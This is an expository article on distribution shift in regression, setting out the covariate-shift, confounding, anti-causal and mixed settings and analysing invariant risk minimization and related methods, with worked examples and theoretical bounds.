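# Covariate shift, confounding, anti-causal prediction and mixed cases: four settings for distribution shift in regression and the methods that suit them

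## Distribution shift in regression and the four settings

Regression is the prediction of a number from other numbers, such as the price of a flat from its floor area and its distance from the city centre. The number to predict is the target, Y, and the inputs are the covariates, X. An analyst fits a model to examples where both are known, then uses it on new cases where only the covariates are known. Textbook theory assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice, a hospital may adopt a model that another hospital built, or a firm may keep using last year's model, and some of the relationships in the training data may no longer hold.

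This mismatch goes by the name of distribution shift (also dataset shift, data shift or domain shift). How much harm it does, and which fitting method copes best, depends on the causal relations among the variables. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, compared methods in four settings:

- **Covariate shift.** The distribution of the covariates changes, while the distribution of the target given the covariates stays as it was.
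- **Hidden confounding.** An unobserved variable, the confounder, causes both a covariate and the target.
- **Anti-causal prediction.** At least one covariate is an effect of the target, as a symptom is an effect of a disease.
- **The mixed (or hybrid) case.** A hidden confounder and an anti-causal covariate are both present.

### Environments, average risk and worst-case risk

For example, a city planner might want to estimate each household's monthly electricity use. A survey gives the floor area of each home, X₁, and the amount of the household's last electricity bill, X₂. The planner has meter readings, Y, only for two towns that took part in a trial, and wants a model that works in other towns. Floor area affects electricity use, since larger homes have more rooms to light and heat. Use in turn affects the bill, through a tariff that differs between towns. Household income, H, which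 the survey left out, plausibly affects floor area, use and the bill.

Each town is an environment: a source of data with its own joint distribution of covariates and target. Different years, laboratories or measuring devices can be environments too. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there, which in regression is usually the expected squared error:

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[(Y − f(X))²]

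The standard way to fit f is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The analyst pools the training data from all environments and picks the f with the smallest average loss. With unlimited data this amounts to minimizing the average risk

R(f) = Σₑ πₑ Rₑ(f),

where the sum runs over the training environments and πₑ is the share of the data that comes from environment e. If f is linear, ERM is ordinary least squares, and its coefficients are E[XXᵀ]⁻¹E[XY], with both expectations taken over the pooled data.

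A low average over two trial towns says little about a third town. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore judged a predictor by its out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, which is its largest risk over the set 𝓔 of all environments it might meet, including unseen ones:

R_OOD(f) = max over e in 𝓔 of Rₑ(f)

The OOD problem is to find the f that minimizes this maximum. Suppose one model has a risk of 1 in both trial towns but a risk of 50 in a town with an unusual tariff, and a second model has a risk of 4 everywhere. ERM selects the first and the OOD criterion selects the second. The OOD criterion does not account for how rare towns with unusual tariffs are, so if they are very rare, the planner may well do better overall with the first model.

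The criterion also needs some limit on what the unseen environments can look like. Chen and Bühlmann (2020) discuss a related problem, domain adaptation, in which the analyst has covariates but no targets from the place where the model will be used. They note in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* that this problem is ill-posed without assumptions relating the old data to the new, because nobody can learn a good model for an arbitrary target dataset. The planner has even less information, with no data at all from the new towns. Causal assumptions are one way to relate the old towns to the new ones.

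### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that say how each variable gets its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. For the planner, ignoring income, the model might read:

- floor area ← noise
- use ← (a constant × floor area) + noise
- bill ← (the tariff × use) + noise

The arrow in the last line means that a change in use alters the bill, but a misprinted bill does not alter use. Algebra alone would not show this direction, because the line could be rearranged to give use in terms of the bill. A graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect summarizes the equations, here floor area → use → bill. To simulate data, one works through the equations in the order of the arrows.

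Such a model also lets us specify precisely how environments can differ. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged, and each intervention yields a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues used valid interventions to define the set 𝓔. An intervention is valid if it meets three conditions: the graph still has no cycles, the expected value of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. The second condition rules out environments where floor area has a different effect on electricity use, since no model built on the old data could succeed there. The third condition limits the noise in Y, which sets a minimum squared error for every predictor. If that noise could grow without limit, every predictor would have infinite OOD risk and the criterion could not rank them.

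Everything else may change, even drastically. In their introductory example, Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment where X₂ is always one million, whatever the value of Y. A predictor that puts any weight on X₂ does very badly there.

### The linear model and its four versions

Ahuja and colleagues obtain all four settings from one linear structural causal model, whose form they took over from Arjovsky and colleagues. It has a hidden variable H, two groups of covariates X₁ and X₂, and the target Y:

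- H ← noise with variance σₑ²
- X₁ ← w(H→X₁)·H + noise with variance σₑ²
- Y ← w(X₁→Y)·X₁ + w(H→Y)·H + noise with variance σₑ²
- X₂ ← w(Y→X₂)·Y + w(H→X₂)·H + noise with variance 1

Each w is the weight on one arrow of the graph. All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. Only σₑ, the noise scale of H, X₁ and Y, varies with the environment e. Ahuja and colleagues used two training environments, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. In their simulations, H, X₁ and X₂ are vectors, and the weights are matrices or vectors, mostly with random Gaussian entries. The regressions they report have ten covariates in all.

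No version has an arrow from X₂ to Y. X₂ can still help predict Y in the training data, either through Y's effect on it or through H. It is then a spurious covariate, which means it predicts the target without causing it, through a link that may change. Setting some of the weights to zero gives the four settings.

| Setting | H → X₁ | X₁ → Y | H → Y | Y → X₂ | H → X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | active | active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
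| Hidden confounding | active | active | active | 0 | active |
| Anti-causal | 0 | active | 0 | active | 0 |
| Mixed | active | active | active | active | active |

Under covariate shift, the graph is the chain H → X₁ → Y, and X₂ is unconnected to the other variables. H is hidden but does not confound X₁ and Y, because it adds variance to X₁ and affects Y only through X₁. In the planner's survey, this would be the case if income determined the size of the home and had no other effect on electricity use, and if X₂ were something irrelevant like the house number.

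With hidden confounding, arrows run from H to X₁, Y and X₂, and another runs from X₁ to Y. For example, the survey might record the price of the family's petrol car instead of the electricity bill. The car and electricity use do not affect each other, but richer households tend to own more expensive cars and use more electricity, so the price of the car helps predict electricity use.

The anti-causal graph is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, in which floor area affects use and use affects the bill. Income (H) plays no part. Only part of the input is anti-causal, because X₁ is still a cause of Y. The table does not cover purely anti-causal problems, in which every covariate is an effect of the target. The mixed graph has all five arrows. It is probably the most realistic description of the planner's survey, since income could also affect the bill directly, for instance if richer households choose more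 expensive contracts.

The definitions of these settings vary, even within the work of one research group. In Ahuja's slides for the conference talk on the paper, the confounder H has arrows only to Y and X₂, and the paper's theorems likewise require the causal part of the input to be independent of the noise in Y. The simulated regressions add an arrow from H to X₁, so the covariate that causes Y is confounded too. This makes the problem harder, and the weight of X₁ that best predicts Y may no longer equal its causal effect. The slides also present covariate shift as the result of a selection step that makes some combinations of X₁, X₂ and Y more likely to enter the dataset than others. The simulated regressions for this setting have no selection step, and X₂ is just noise.

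### A one-dimensional example

If each variable is a single number and every active weight is 1, the model is simple enough to solve by hand. The two training environments are equally large, with σₑ² = 0.04 in the first and σₑ² = 4 in the second, the squares of the two standard deviations above. N with a subscript denotes a variable's own noise. H, N₁ and N_Y have variance σₑ², and N₂ has variance 1 in both environments.

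| Setting | X₁ | Y | X₂ | Variance of X₁ | Variance of Y | Variance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | H + N₁ | X₁ + N_Y | N₂ | 2σₑ² | 3σₑ² | 1 |
| Hidden confounding | H + N₁ | X₁ + H + N_Y | H + N₂ | 2σₑ² | 6σₑ² | σₑ² + 1 |
| Anti-causal | N₁ | X₁ + N_Y | Y + N₂ | σₑ² | 2σₑ² | 2σₑ² + 1 |
| Mixed | H + N₁ | X₁ + H + N_Y | Y + H + N₂ | 2σₑ² | 6σₑ² | 11σₑ² + 1 |

The variances follow from substitution. In the mixed case, for example, Y = 2H + N₁ + N_Y, so X₂ = 3H + N₁ + N_Y + N₂, and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1)σₑ² + 1.

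The fixed noise in X₂ is what makes the example interesting. H, X₁ and Y all grow and shrink together with σₑ, so the strength of the link between X₁ and Y is the same in both environments. The noise in X₂ does not scale with them. In the first environment it swamps whatever X₂ has to do with Y, and in the second it is small by comparison. The squared correlation with Y, which is the share of Y's variance that a straight line in one covariate can account for, shows the difference:

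| Setting | X₁ and Y, both environments | X₂ and Y, σₑ² = 0.04 | X₂ and Y, σₑ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden confounding | 75% | 3% | 53% |
| Anti-causal | 50% | 7% | 89% |
| Mixed | 75% | 30% | 95% |

In the anti-causal and mixed settings, an analyst who saw only the second environment would rate X₂ as the better of the two covariates, even though it is much worse than the other in the first environment.

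Treating the pooled data as a single environment makes it easier to solve for ERM. All the variables have mean zero, and every variance and covariance in the example is a constant plus a multiple of σₑ². Pooling two equally large environments averages these quantities, so least squares on the pooled data gives the same coefficients as least squares in a single environment with σ² = (0.04 + 4)/2 = 2.02. This is about half the second environment's value but about 50 times the first's, so the noisier environment has most of the influence on the fit.

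### Why the graph is not enough

Two problems can share a graph and still call for different methods, because it also matters which equation differs between environments. The anti-causal chain X₁ → Y → X₂ shows this in a few lines. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(y | x₁) · P(x₂ | y).

The distribution of X₁ does not appear on the right-hand side. So if towns differ only in the sizes of their homes, and floor area affects use and use affects the bill in the same way everywhere, the distribution of use given both covariates is the same in every town. This is covariate shift by the usual definition, even though one of the covariates is an effect of the target, and the planner can safely use the bill. If the towns differ in their tariffs instead, P(x₂ | y) changes, and so does the best way to combine the two covariates. The best combination also changes if towns differ in how much use varies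 among homes of equal size, because that alters P(y | x₁).

In the benchmark of Ahuja and colleagues, the noise scales of H, X₁ and Y all change together across environments, while the equation for X₂ stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier tried two versions of their own simulation, both with the same graph. In one, the environment sets the noise in Y and the noise in X₂ stays at 1, as in the later benchmark. In the other, the noise in Y is constant and the noise in X₂ varies.

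Chen and Bühlmann centre their theory on the same question, and use hammers on their causal graphs to mark where the data change. Among other methods, they analysed domain invariant projection, which finds a combination of covariates that has the same distribution in the old and new data. They proved that in linear models this method has a low error on the new data when the problem is anti-causal and the distribution of the target does not change. If that distribution does change, the method does no better than a model fitted to the old data alone, even though the causal graph is the same. Chen and Bühlmann use "anticausal" to mean that every covariate descends from the target, and "mixed" to mean that some covariates are causes and others effects. What Ahuja and colleagues call the anti-causal setting would therefore be a mixed problem for Chen and Bühlmann.

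Some researchers add information to the causal graph about which variables' equations may vary between environments. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) uses selection diagrams, in which an extra square node points at each of these variables. Deciding where to put the square nodes generally takes domain knowledge. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) extends the idea to several types of change and gives a graphical test for whether a given predictive distribution is stable under them.

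*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors catch some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. The square node for screening policy then points only at weight loss. A model that diagnoses cancer from weight loss becomes less reliable, even though smoking raises the risk of cancer as much as before.

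### Where the four settings come from

The distinction between predicting an effect and predicting a cause entered machine learning mainly through *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper considers the simplest case, in which one of two variables causes the other and there is no confounder. It also assumes that the mechanism that turns cause into effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

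If X causes Y and the distribution of X changes, there is no reason for P(Y given X) to change, and the result is covariate shift. If Y causes X, the stable part is P(X given Y), and a change in the distribution of Y will in general alter P(Y given X), which is what a predictor needs. The second situation is common. One example is handwritten digit recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the software has to infer the intention from the image.

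Schölkopf later described in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) how the idea arose. The group had hoped to make classifiers robust by basing them on causal mechanisms, and then noticed that many classifiers predict a cause from its effects.

A two-variable analysis cannot cover cases where the covariates include both causes and effects of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues took up that situation seven years later. Their introductory example is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂. In their simulations, X₁ and X₂ have ten dimensions each, and they add the hidden variable H in half of the set-ups to deliberately violate the simpler model. They used these data to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that seeks a predictor that is optimal in all training environments at once.

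Ahuja and colleagues point out that those comparisons covered only the anti-causal and mixed settings. In both, Y causes at least one covariate, which suits IRM well. Other researchers had reported that ERM did as well as IRM or better on many image datasets, so Ahuja and colleagues added covariate shift and pure confounding to find out when IRM is worth using at all. They published the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

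### The older classification by probabilities

Most of the literature sorts shifts in another way, by asking which parts of the joint distribution change. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) · P(X) = P(X given Y) · P(Y)

Letting one factor change while the other stays fixed gives four types. The names below are those that Butler and colleagues use.

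| Type | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| Anti-causal features shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) |

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that they contradict one another. Some require P(Y given X) to stay fixed, others mention only a change in the inputs or in the data as a whole, and one defines covariate shift by a change in P(Y given X). They propose tying each type of shift to a causal direction, so that covariate shift can occur only where X causes Y, as in detecting card fraud from a customer's behaviour, and prior probability shift only where Y causes X, as in medical diagnosis from symptoms. They class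 the last type in the table as a second form of concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that the literature often does not say what happens to the distributions that a definition leaves out, such as P(X) under prior probability shift.

A more technical difficulty is that the training data determine P(Y given X) only at values of X that can occur in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that if the new data contain other values, there is no definite answer to whether P(Y given X) has changed at those values. If all the homes in the trial towns were under 150 square metres, the data would not determine the "old" relation between floor area and use for a mansion. The Gaussian example above avoids this problem because a Gaussian variable can in principle take any value, but with σₑ² = 0.04 large values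 are so rare that a finite sample will contain none.

The two classifications share some terms but divide the cases differently, as the one-dimensional example shows. In all four settings, P(X), P(Y), P(Y given X) and P(X given Y) change between the example's two environments. In the setting that Ahuja and colleagues call covariate shift, Y = X₁ + N_Y, and the variance of N_Y rises from 0.04 to 4. P(Y given X) therefore changes, so their benchmark for covariate shift does not meet the strict definition in the table. The expected value of Y given the covariates, however, is X₁ in both environments. That is enough for squared error, because the best prediction is the expected value, and the condition in their theorem on covariate shift applies only to expected values.

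Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed shifts in which both factors change at once, but set them aside because they considered such shifts rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues, however, consider joint shifts more common than not, at least in healthcare. Confounding alone can produce a joint shift, because P(X), P(Y) and P(Y given X) can all change when the distribution of a hidden common cause changes, even if every causal mechanism stays the same.

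The pure types also don't identify the cause of a shift, and the remedy may depend on the cause. In an invented example from Butler and colleagues, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital, where investigators see that the input data have a different distribution. They try the standard correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different readings, and the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

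Amos Storkey gave the general reason in 2009, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Without a shift, a model of P(Y given X) can predict well whatever the causal order of the variables. But if the data did not arise by X causing Y, a shift will also implicitly alter P(Y given X). Good performance before the shift is therefore no evidence that the model will predict well after it.

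## The invariant predictor and the methods that look for it

A shift does little harm to a model that relies only on relationships that stay the same. For example, if income plays no part in the planner's survey, a model based on floor area alone would also work in towns with other tariffs. Ahuja and colleagues expressed this idea as two assumptions and proved that such a model solves the OOD problem when both hold.

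### The invariance condition and the sufficiency condition

A representation, Φ, is a function that turns the covariates into features. It may select some covariates, combine them, or leave them as they are. The invariance condition requires that some representation Φ* satisfies, for every value z of its features and in every environment e,

Eₑ[Y | Φ*(X) = z] = m(z) and Varₑ[Y | Φ*(X) = z] = ξ²,

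where neither the function m nor the number ξ² depends on e. The invariant predictor is then m(Φ*(X)). For the planner, Φ* keeps the floor area and drops the bill, and m multiplies the floor area by a constant. Under covariate shift, Φ* keeps everything, because the expected value of Y given all the covariates is already the same everywhere.

The other assumption, which could be called the sufficiency condition, is that Y is independent of X given Φ*(X) in at least one possible environment, q. A town where every household pays the same flat fee for electricity would qualify, since the bill there contains no information about use. The planner needs no data from such a town, as long as it belongs to 𝓔, the set of possible environments. Under covariate shift the condition holds automatically, because Φ* leaves nothing out.

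### Why the invariant predictor minimizes OOD risk

The proof compares the invariant predictor with an arbitrary predictor f. Let Z = Φ*(X).

1. In any environment, the risk of the invariant predictor is the expected squared distance between Y and its conditional mean m(Z). That is the conditional variance, ξ². The risk is the same everywhere, so the OOD risk is also ξ².
2. In environment q, the error of f splits into two parts: Y − f(X) = [Y − m(Z)] + [m(Z) − f(X)]. Squaring and taking expectations gives R_q(f) = ξ² + E_q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] + 2E_q[(Y − m(Z))(m(Z) − f(X))].
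3. The last term is zero. In q, the expected value of Y given all of X is m(Z), so for any fixed X the factor Y − m(Z) averages to zero, while the other factor is a constant.
4. The middle term is a square and cannot be negative, so R_q(f) ≥ ξ². The OOD risk of f is at least its risk in q, so it is at least ξ² too.

No predictor can therefore have a lower OOD risk than the invariant one.

Step 3 fails without the sufficiency condition, and the invariant predictor can then be a poor choice. Suppose that Y = X₁ + N_Y and the bill is X₂ = tY + N₂, where t is the tariff and X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The invariant predictor, X₁, has a risk of 1 in every town. If all possible tariffs lie between 1 and 1.2, the predictor 0.45X₁ + 0.5X₂ uses the bill and has a worst-case risk of about 0.50, half that of the invariant predictor. But if a town with a flat fee (t = 0) is possible, the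 same predictor has a risk of 1.55 there, which is higher than the invariant predictor's. So the case for ignoring the bill depends on how seriously the planner takes the possibility of flat-fee towns.

The invariance condition requires both the mean and the variance of Y given Φ(X) to be constant across environments. Losing the constant mean is much more serious, because if the mean changes between environments for every informative Φ, there is no single function m to learn. If only the variance changes, the invariant predictor's OOD risk is the variance in the noisiest environment, but step 4 shows only that every other predictor's risk is at least the variance in q. If q has less noise, this bound is below the invariant predictor's risk, so step 4 does not rule out a better predictor.

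The regression benchmark of Ahuja and colleagues has this problem, because the noise in Y changes between its environments and so violates the constant-variance premise of their own proposition. Assuming that q is one of the noisiest environments fixes this, and they do assume it in the classification version of their proof. If 𝓔 contains every valid intervention, as Arjovsky and colleagues propose, such a q exists in the anti-causal setting. It is the environment with the most noise in Y, with X₂ replaced by something unrelated.

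### Invariant risk minimization

The analyst does not know Φ* and has to look for it in the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues write IRM's version of this search as a problem with two levels. Choose a representation Φ and a function g on top of it that minimize

Σₑ Rₑ(g(Φ(X))), subject to: in every training environment e, no other function of Φ(X) has a lower risk than g.

The outer level minimizes the total risk, and the inner level is a set of constraints, each of which is itself a minimization problem. With squared error, the constraints mean that the expected value of Y given Φ(X) is the same in all training environments, at least for feature values that occur in more than one of them. The outer level is needed because useless representations can also be invariant. For example, a model that ignores the covariates and always predicts zero meets the constraints whenever Y has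 mean zero in every environment.

The problem is hard to solve in this form because every candidate Φ requires a new minimization in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that measures how far g is from satisfying the equations that define a least-squares solution in each environment. They had first considered penalizing the distance between g and the best coefficients in each environment, but that penalty can grow without bound as the representation approaches the right answer. Suppose Φ keeps X₁ and multiplies X₂ by a factor c. As c approaches zero, least squares inflates the coefficient of X₂ to undo the shrinking, and the distance grows with it. The penalty they chose is a smooth function of c.

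Another difficulty is that an optimizer can cheat by dividing Φ by a large number and multiplying g by the same number. The predictions stay the same but the penalty shrinks. Fixing g in advance prevents this, and for linear predictors it is enough to let g be multiplication by the number 1. The representation then does all the work and Φ(X) is itself the prediction. The resulting method, IRMv1, minimizes

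Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [d/ds Rₑ(s·Φ) at s = 1]² }.

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in environment e. With squared error it equals 2Eₑ[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)]. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the risk in any of them. Setting the weight λ to 0 gives ERM, and a large λ forces the derivatives towards zero.

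The penalty is not convex even for linear models, so the result can depend on where the optimization starts. The zero predictor always has a penalty of zero, and only the risk term moves the optimization away from it.

### Invariant causal prediction, risk extrapolation and group DRO

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016, and IRM grew out of it. ICP fits a regression on each subset of the covariates and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. It keeps only the covariates that belong to every subset that passes. This makes it conservative, and in the simulations of Arjovsky and colleagues it rejected most covariates as direct causes. The number of subsets doubles with each extra covariate, so ten covariates give 1,024. ICP also requires the causes of Y to be among the measured covariates,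 which is unrealistic when the inputs are pixels. If the noise in Y varies between environments, as in the regression benchmark, the residuals differ even for the correct subset, which should then fail the test.

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which David Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the variance of the training risks to the objective, so that it favours predictors that do equally well everywhere. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that V-REx and similar methods rest on a stronger requirement than IRM does, because they want the whole distribution of Y given the features to be invariant and not just its mean. The one-dimensional anti-causal example shows how much this can matter. There the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

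[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²]·σₑ² + b².

This is the same in both environments only if a = 0 and b = 1. With a strong enough penalty, V-REx would predict from the bill alone, which has a risk of 1 in both environments, and leave out the only covariate that causes Y. If the noise in Y were constant and the noise in X₂ varied, V-REx would correctly predict from X₁ alone.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest risk among the training environments, whereas the OOD criterion also covers environments the analyst has not seen. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, the group DRO solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Group DRO therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and it protects against mixtures of the training environments but not against anything more extreme.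 In the same anti-causal example, it fits the noisier environment and ignores the other, which gives 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. The largest training risk is then 0.8, compared with 4 for the invariant predictor, but the weight on the bill is higher than the roughly 0.67 under ERM. Some variants subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that noisy environments do not dominate, but the equivalence with a weighted average still applies.

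### How much data the methods need

Ahuja and colleagues worked out how many samples ERM and IRM need. For the analysis, they replaced IRMv1 with a constrained version that takes K candidate predictors, keeps those whose estimated penalty is at most ε, and chooses the one with the lowest average training loss. The threshold ε has to be positive because even the true invariant predictor will rarely have an estimated penalty of exactly zero in a finite sample.

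The penalty contains the square of an expected value, and squaring a sample average overestimates this on average. The estimator instead splits the data from each environment into pairs, multiplies the derivatives at the two points in each pair, and averages the products. Because the two points are independent, this average has the correct expected value. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error.

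In the bounds below, L is the largest possible loss, L′ is the largest possible size of its derivative, ν is the tolerated excess in average risk, and κ is the smallest gap between any candidate's true penalty and the limit ε. The guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Proposition | Method and setting | Sufficient number of samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IRM, any setting | max{16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²} · log(4K/δ) | Average risk within ν of the lowest among candidates that respect the limit on the penalty |
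| 3 | ERM, any setting | (8L²/ν²) · log(2K/δ) | Average risk within ν of the lowest among all candidates |
| 4 | IRM, covariate shift | max{(8L²/ν²) · log(4K/δ), (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(4/δ)} | Average risk within ν of the invariant predictor's |
| 5 | IRM, linear model with confounders or anti-causal covariates | (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2K/δ) | Squared distance from the invariant predictor's coefficients at most ε |

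(The published statement of Proposition 4 has log(2/δ) in its last term, but the proof gives log(4/δ).)

Comparing Propositions 2 and 3 suggests that IRM needs more data. IRM has to estimate the penalty as well as the risk, and if a candidate's penalty is very close to the limit, it takes a huge sample to tell whether it is above or below the limit. But the two methods may converge to different predictors, so the comparison is only fair within a given setting.

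Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor. ERM's bound is then the one in Proposition 3, and for large K, IRM's bound is greater by only (8L²/ν²) · log 2, or about 4% more data with a million candidates and δ = 0.05. These upper bounds give an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't determine which method does better on a given sample. However, they give no reason to prefer IRM in this setting.

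The two methods behave differently when there are confounders or anti-causal covariates. Proposition 17 covers ERM when Y is a linear function of some invariant features plus noise. If the noise is correlated with the covariates in at least one training environment, ERM misses the invariant predictor even with infinite data, unless the correlations from the different environments cancel in the pooled data. This cancellation has probability zero if the environments' shares of the data are drawn at random. The proposition gives no lower bound on the bias, so the bias may be too small to matter in some problems.

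Proposition 5 shows that IRM can get arbitrarily close to the invariant predictor in the same model, though progress may be slow. The distance between their coefficients is at most √ε and the bound on the number of samples grows with 1/ε², so halving the maximum distance multiplies the sample bound by 16. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai pointed out an error in the proof in an earlier version of the paper. In their errata, Ahuja and colleagues correct the proof and state that their main findings are unchanged.

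Proposition 6 extends the result to models where Y is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features. The sample-size formula stays the same, but L′ and K now refer to the larger polynomial model. For infinitely many candidates, a measure of the model's complexity replaces K. In the linear case with n covariates, log K becomes a term that grows slightly faster than n.

### How many environments the methods need

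Even unlimited data from two nearly identical towns cannot show which relationships would change in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore required the training environments to be in linear general position, which roughly means that each new environment rules out wrong answers that the others leave open. For n covariates and a representation of rank r (one that extracts r independent features), their theorem needs more than n − r + n/r environments. With ten covariates, this is more than 7 environments for r = 5 and more than 19 for r = 1.

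Proposition 5 uses a stricter form of this condition with r = 1, so it needs more than 2n − 1 environments. It also has to exclude the zero predictor by assuming that all candidates have coefficients above some minimum size. In the polynomial version, the number of environments grows in proportion to nᵖ, so ten covariates with p = 2 require on the order of 100 environments.

The regression benchmark has ten covariates and two training environments, so the theorem does not cover it. Each environment contributes one equation, which sets the derivative in the penalty to zero. Two equations in ten unknown coefficients typically leave an eight-dimensional surface of solutions, and IRM selects the solution with the lowest average training risk. The theory does not guarantee that this solution is the invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues considered their requirement pessimistic, because two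 environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggested that in such problems the conditional means cannot match unless the representation captures the causal features, but they did not prove when this holds.

### When IRM fails to find the invariant predictor

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied this question for classification, assuming infinite data in each environment. In their model, a label of +1 or −1 determines the means of two groups of Gaussian features: invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The analyst sees a mixture of all the features. If the mixture is linear, the optimum of the full two-level problem is the invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d training environments (apart from degenerate cases). With d or fewer, some predictor that uses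 environmental features satisfies all the constraints and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so the invariant predictor is not IRM's optimum.

Suppose, for example, that two environmental features both have noise of variance 1. Their means are (1, 0) times the label in the first environment and (0, 1) times the label in the second. Each feature is informative in only one environment, so IRM should reject it. But their sum has a mean of 1 times the label and the same variance in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a new environment with means of (−1, −1) times the label, the sum has a mean of −2 times the label, which reverses its relationship to the label.

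For non-linear mixtures, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that behaves like the invariant one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so in practice the penalty would be too small to rule it out. In a new environment that is far from the training data and strongly reverses the correlations, it gets roughly 97.5% or more of cases wrong. The construction proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. It still undermines the hope that a small penalty on flexible models guarantees good behaviour far from the training data, which was the reason for using IRM.

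Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that replacing the two-level problem with a single multiplier introduces a different weakness. In their example, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is a copy of Y that has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ is another copy, which is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The full version of IRM uses only X₁ and predicts 0.8 or −0.8. The version with a single multiplier also uses X₂, and its predictions have a size of 0.96 when the two copies agree and 0.29 when they differ. The losses (half the mean squared error) are as follows.

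| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | IRM with a single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, X₂ wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, X₂ wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, X₂ wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The simplified version does worse than ERM in the test environment, even when it is computed from the exact distributions, with no sampling error. The full version requires the conditional mean of Y to match across environments at each value of the representation. The simplified version checks only one number per environment, so errors at different values can cancel out.

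This objection is weaker for the linear regressions in the benchmark. All the variables there are Gaussian with mean zero, so the expected value of Y given a linear prediction is a straight line through the origin. Its slope describes it completely, and the derivative is zero exactly when the slope is 1. The single multiplier is therefore enough for linear predictors in this model.

Two further points from Kamath and colleagues do apply to regression. An invariant predictor's loss can differ between environments, so when there are several invariant predictors, IRM may choose one that has the lowest training loss but does worse in other environments. They also describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, since a predictor that is invariant in the true distributions may not be invariant in a finite sample. The allowance ε is one way to address this, but the analyst has to choose its size.

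### Theory since 2024

The results so far leave open whether the full two-level problem has the right solution outside simple linear models. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that it does under four conditions. They let 𝓔 contain every distribution in which Y given X₁ follows one fixed law, with no restriction on X₂ and no need for linearity or a causal graph. For regression, the conditions are:

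- Every continuous representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

The last two conditions are mild, and the analyst can satisfy the one on dimensions by choosing a large enough representation. The condition about representations excludes by assumption most of the difficulty that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified, since their misleading predictors are invariant only in training. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition does not hold in general and that nobody has yet worked out which training environments would ensure it in their setting. They also do not address whether IRMv1 can solve the two-level problem. Because they require the whole distribution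 of Y given X₁ to be fixed, their theorem does not cover the benchmark's changing noise either.

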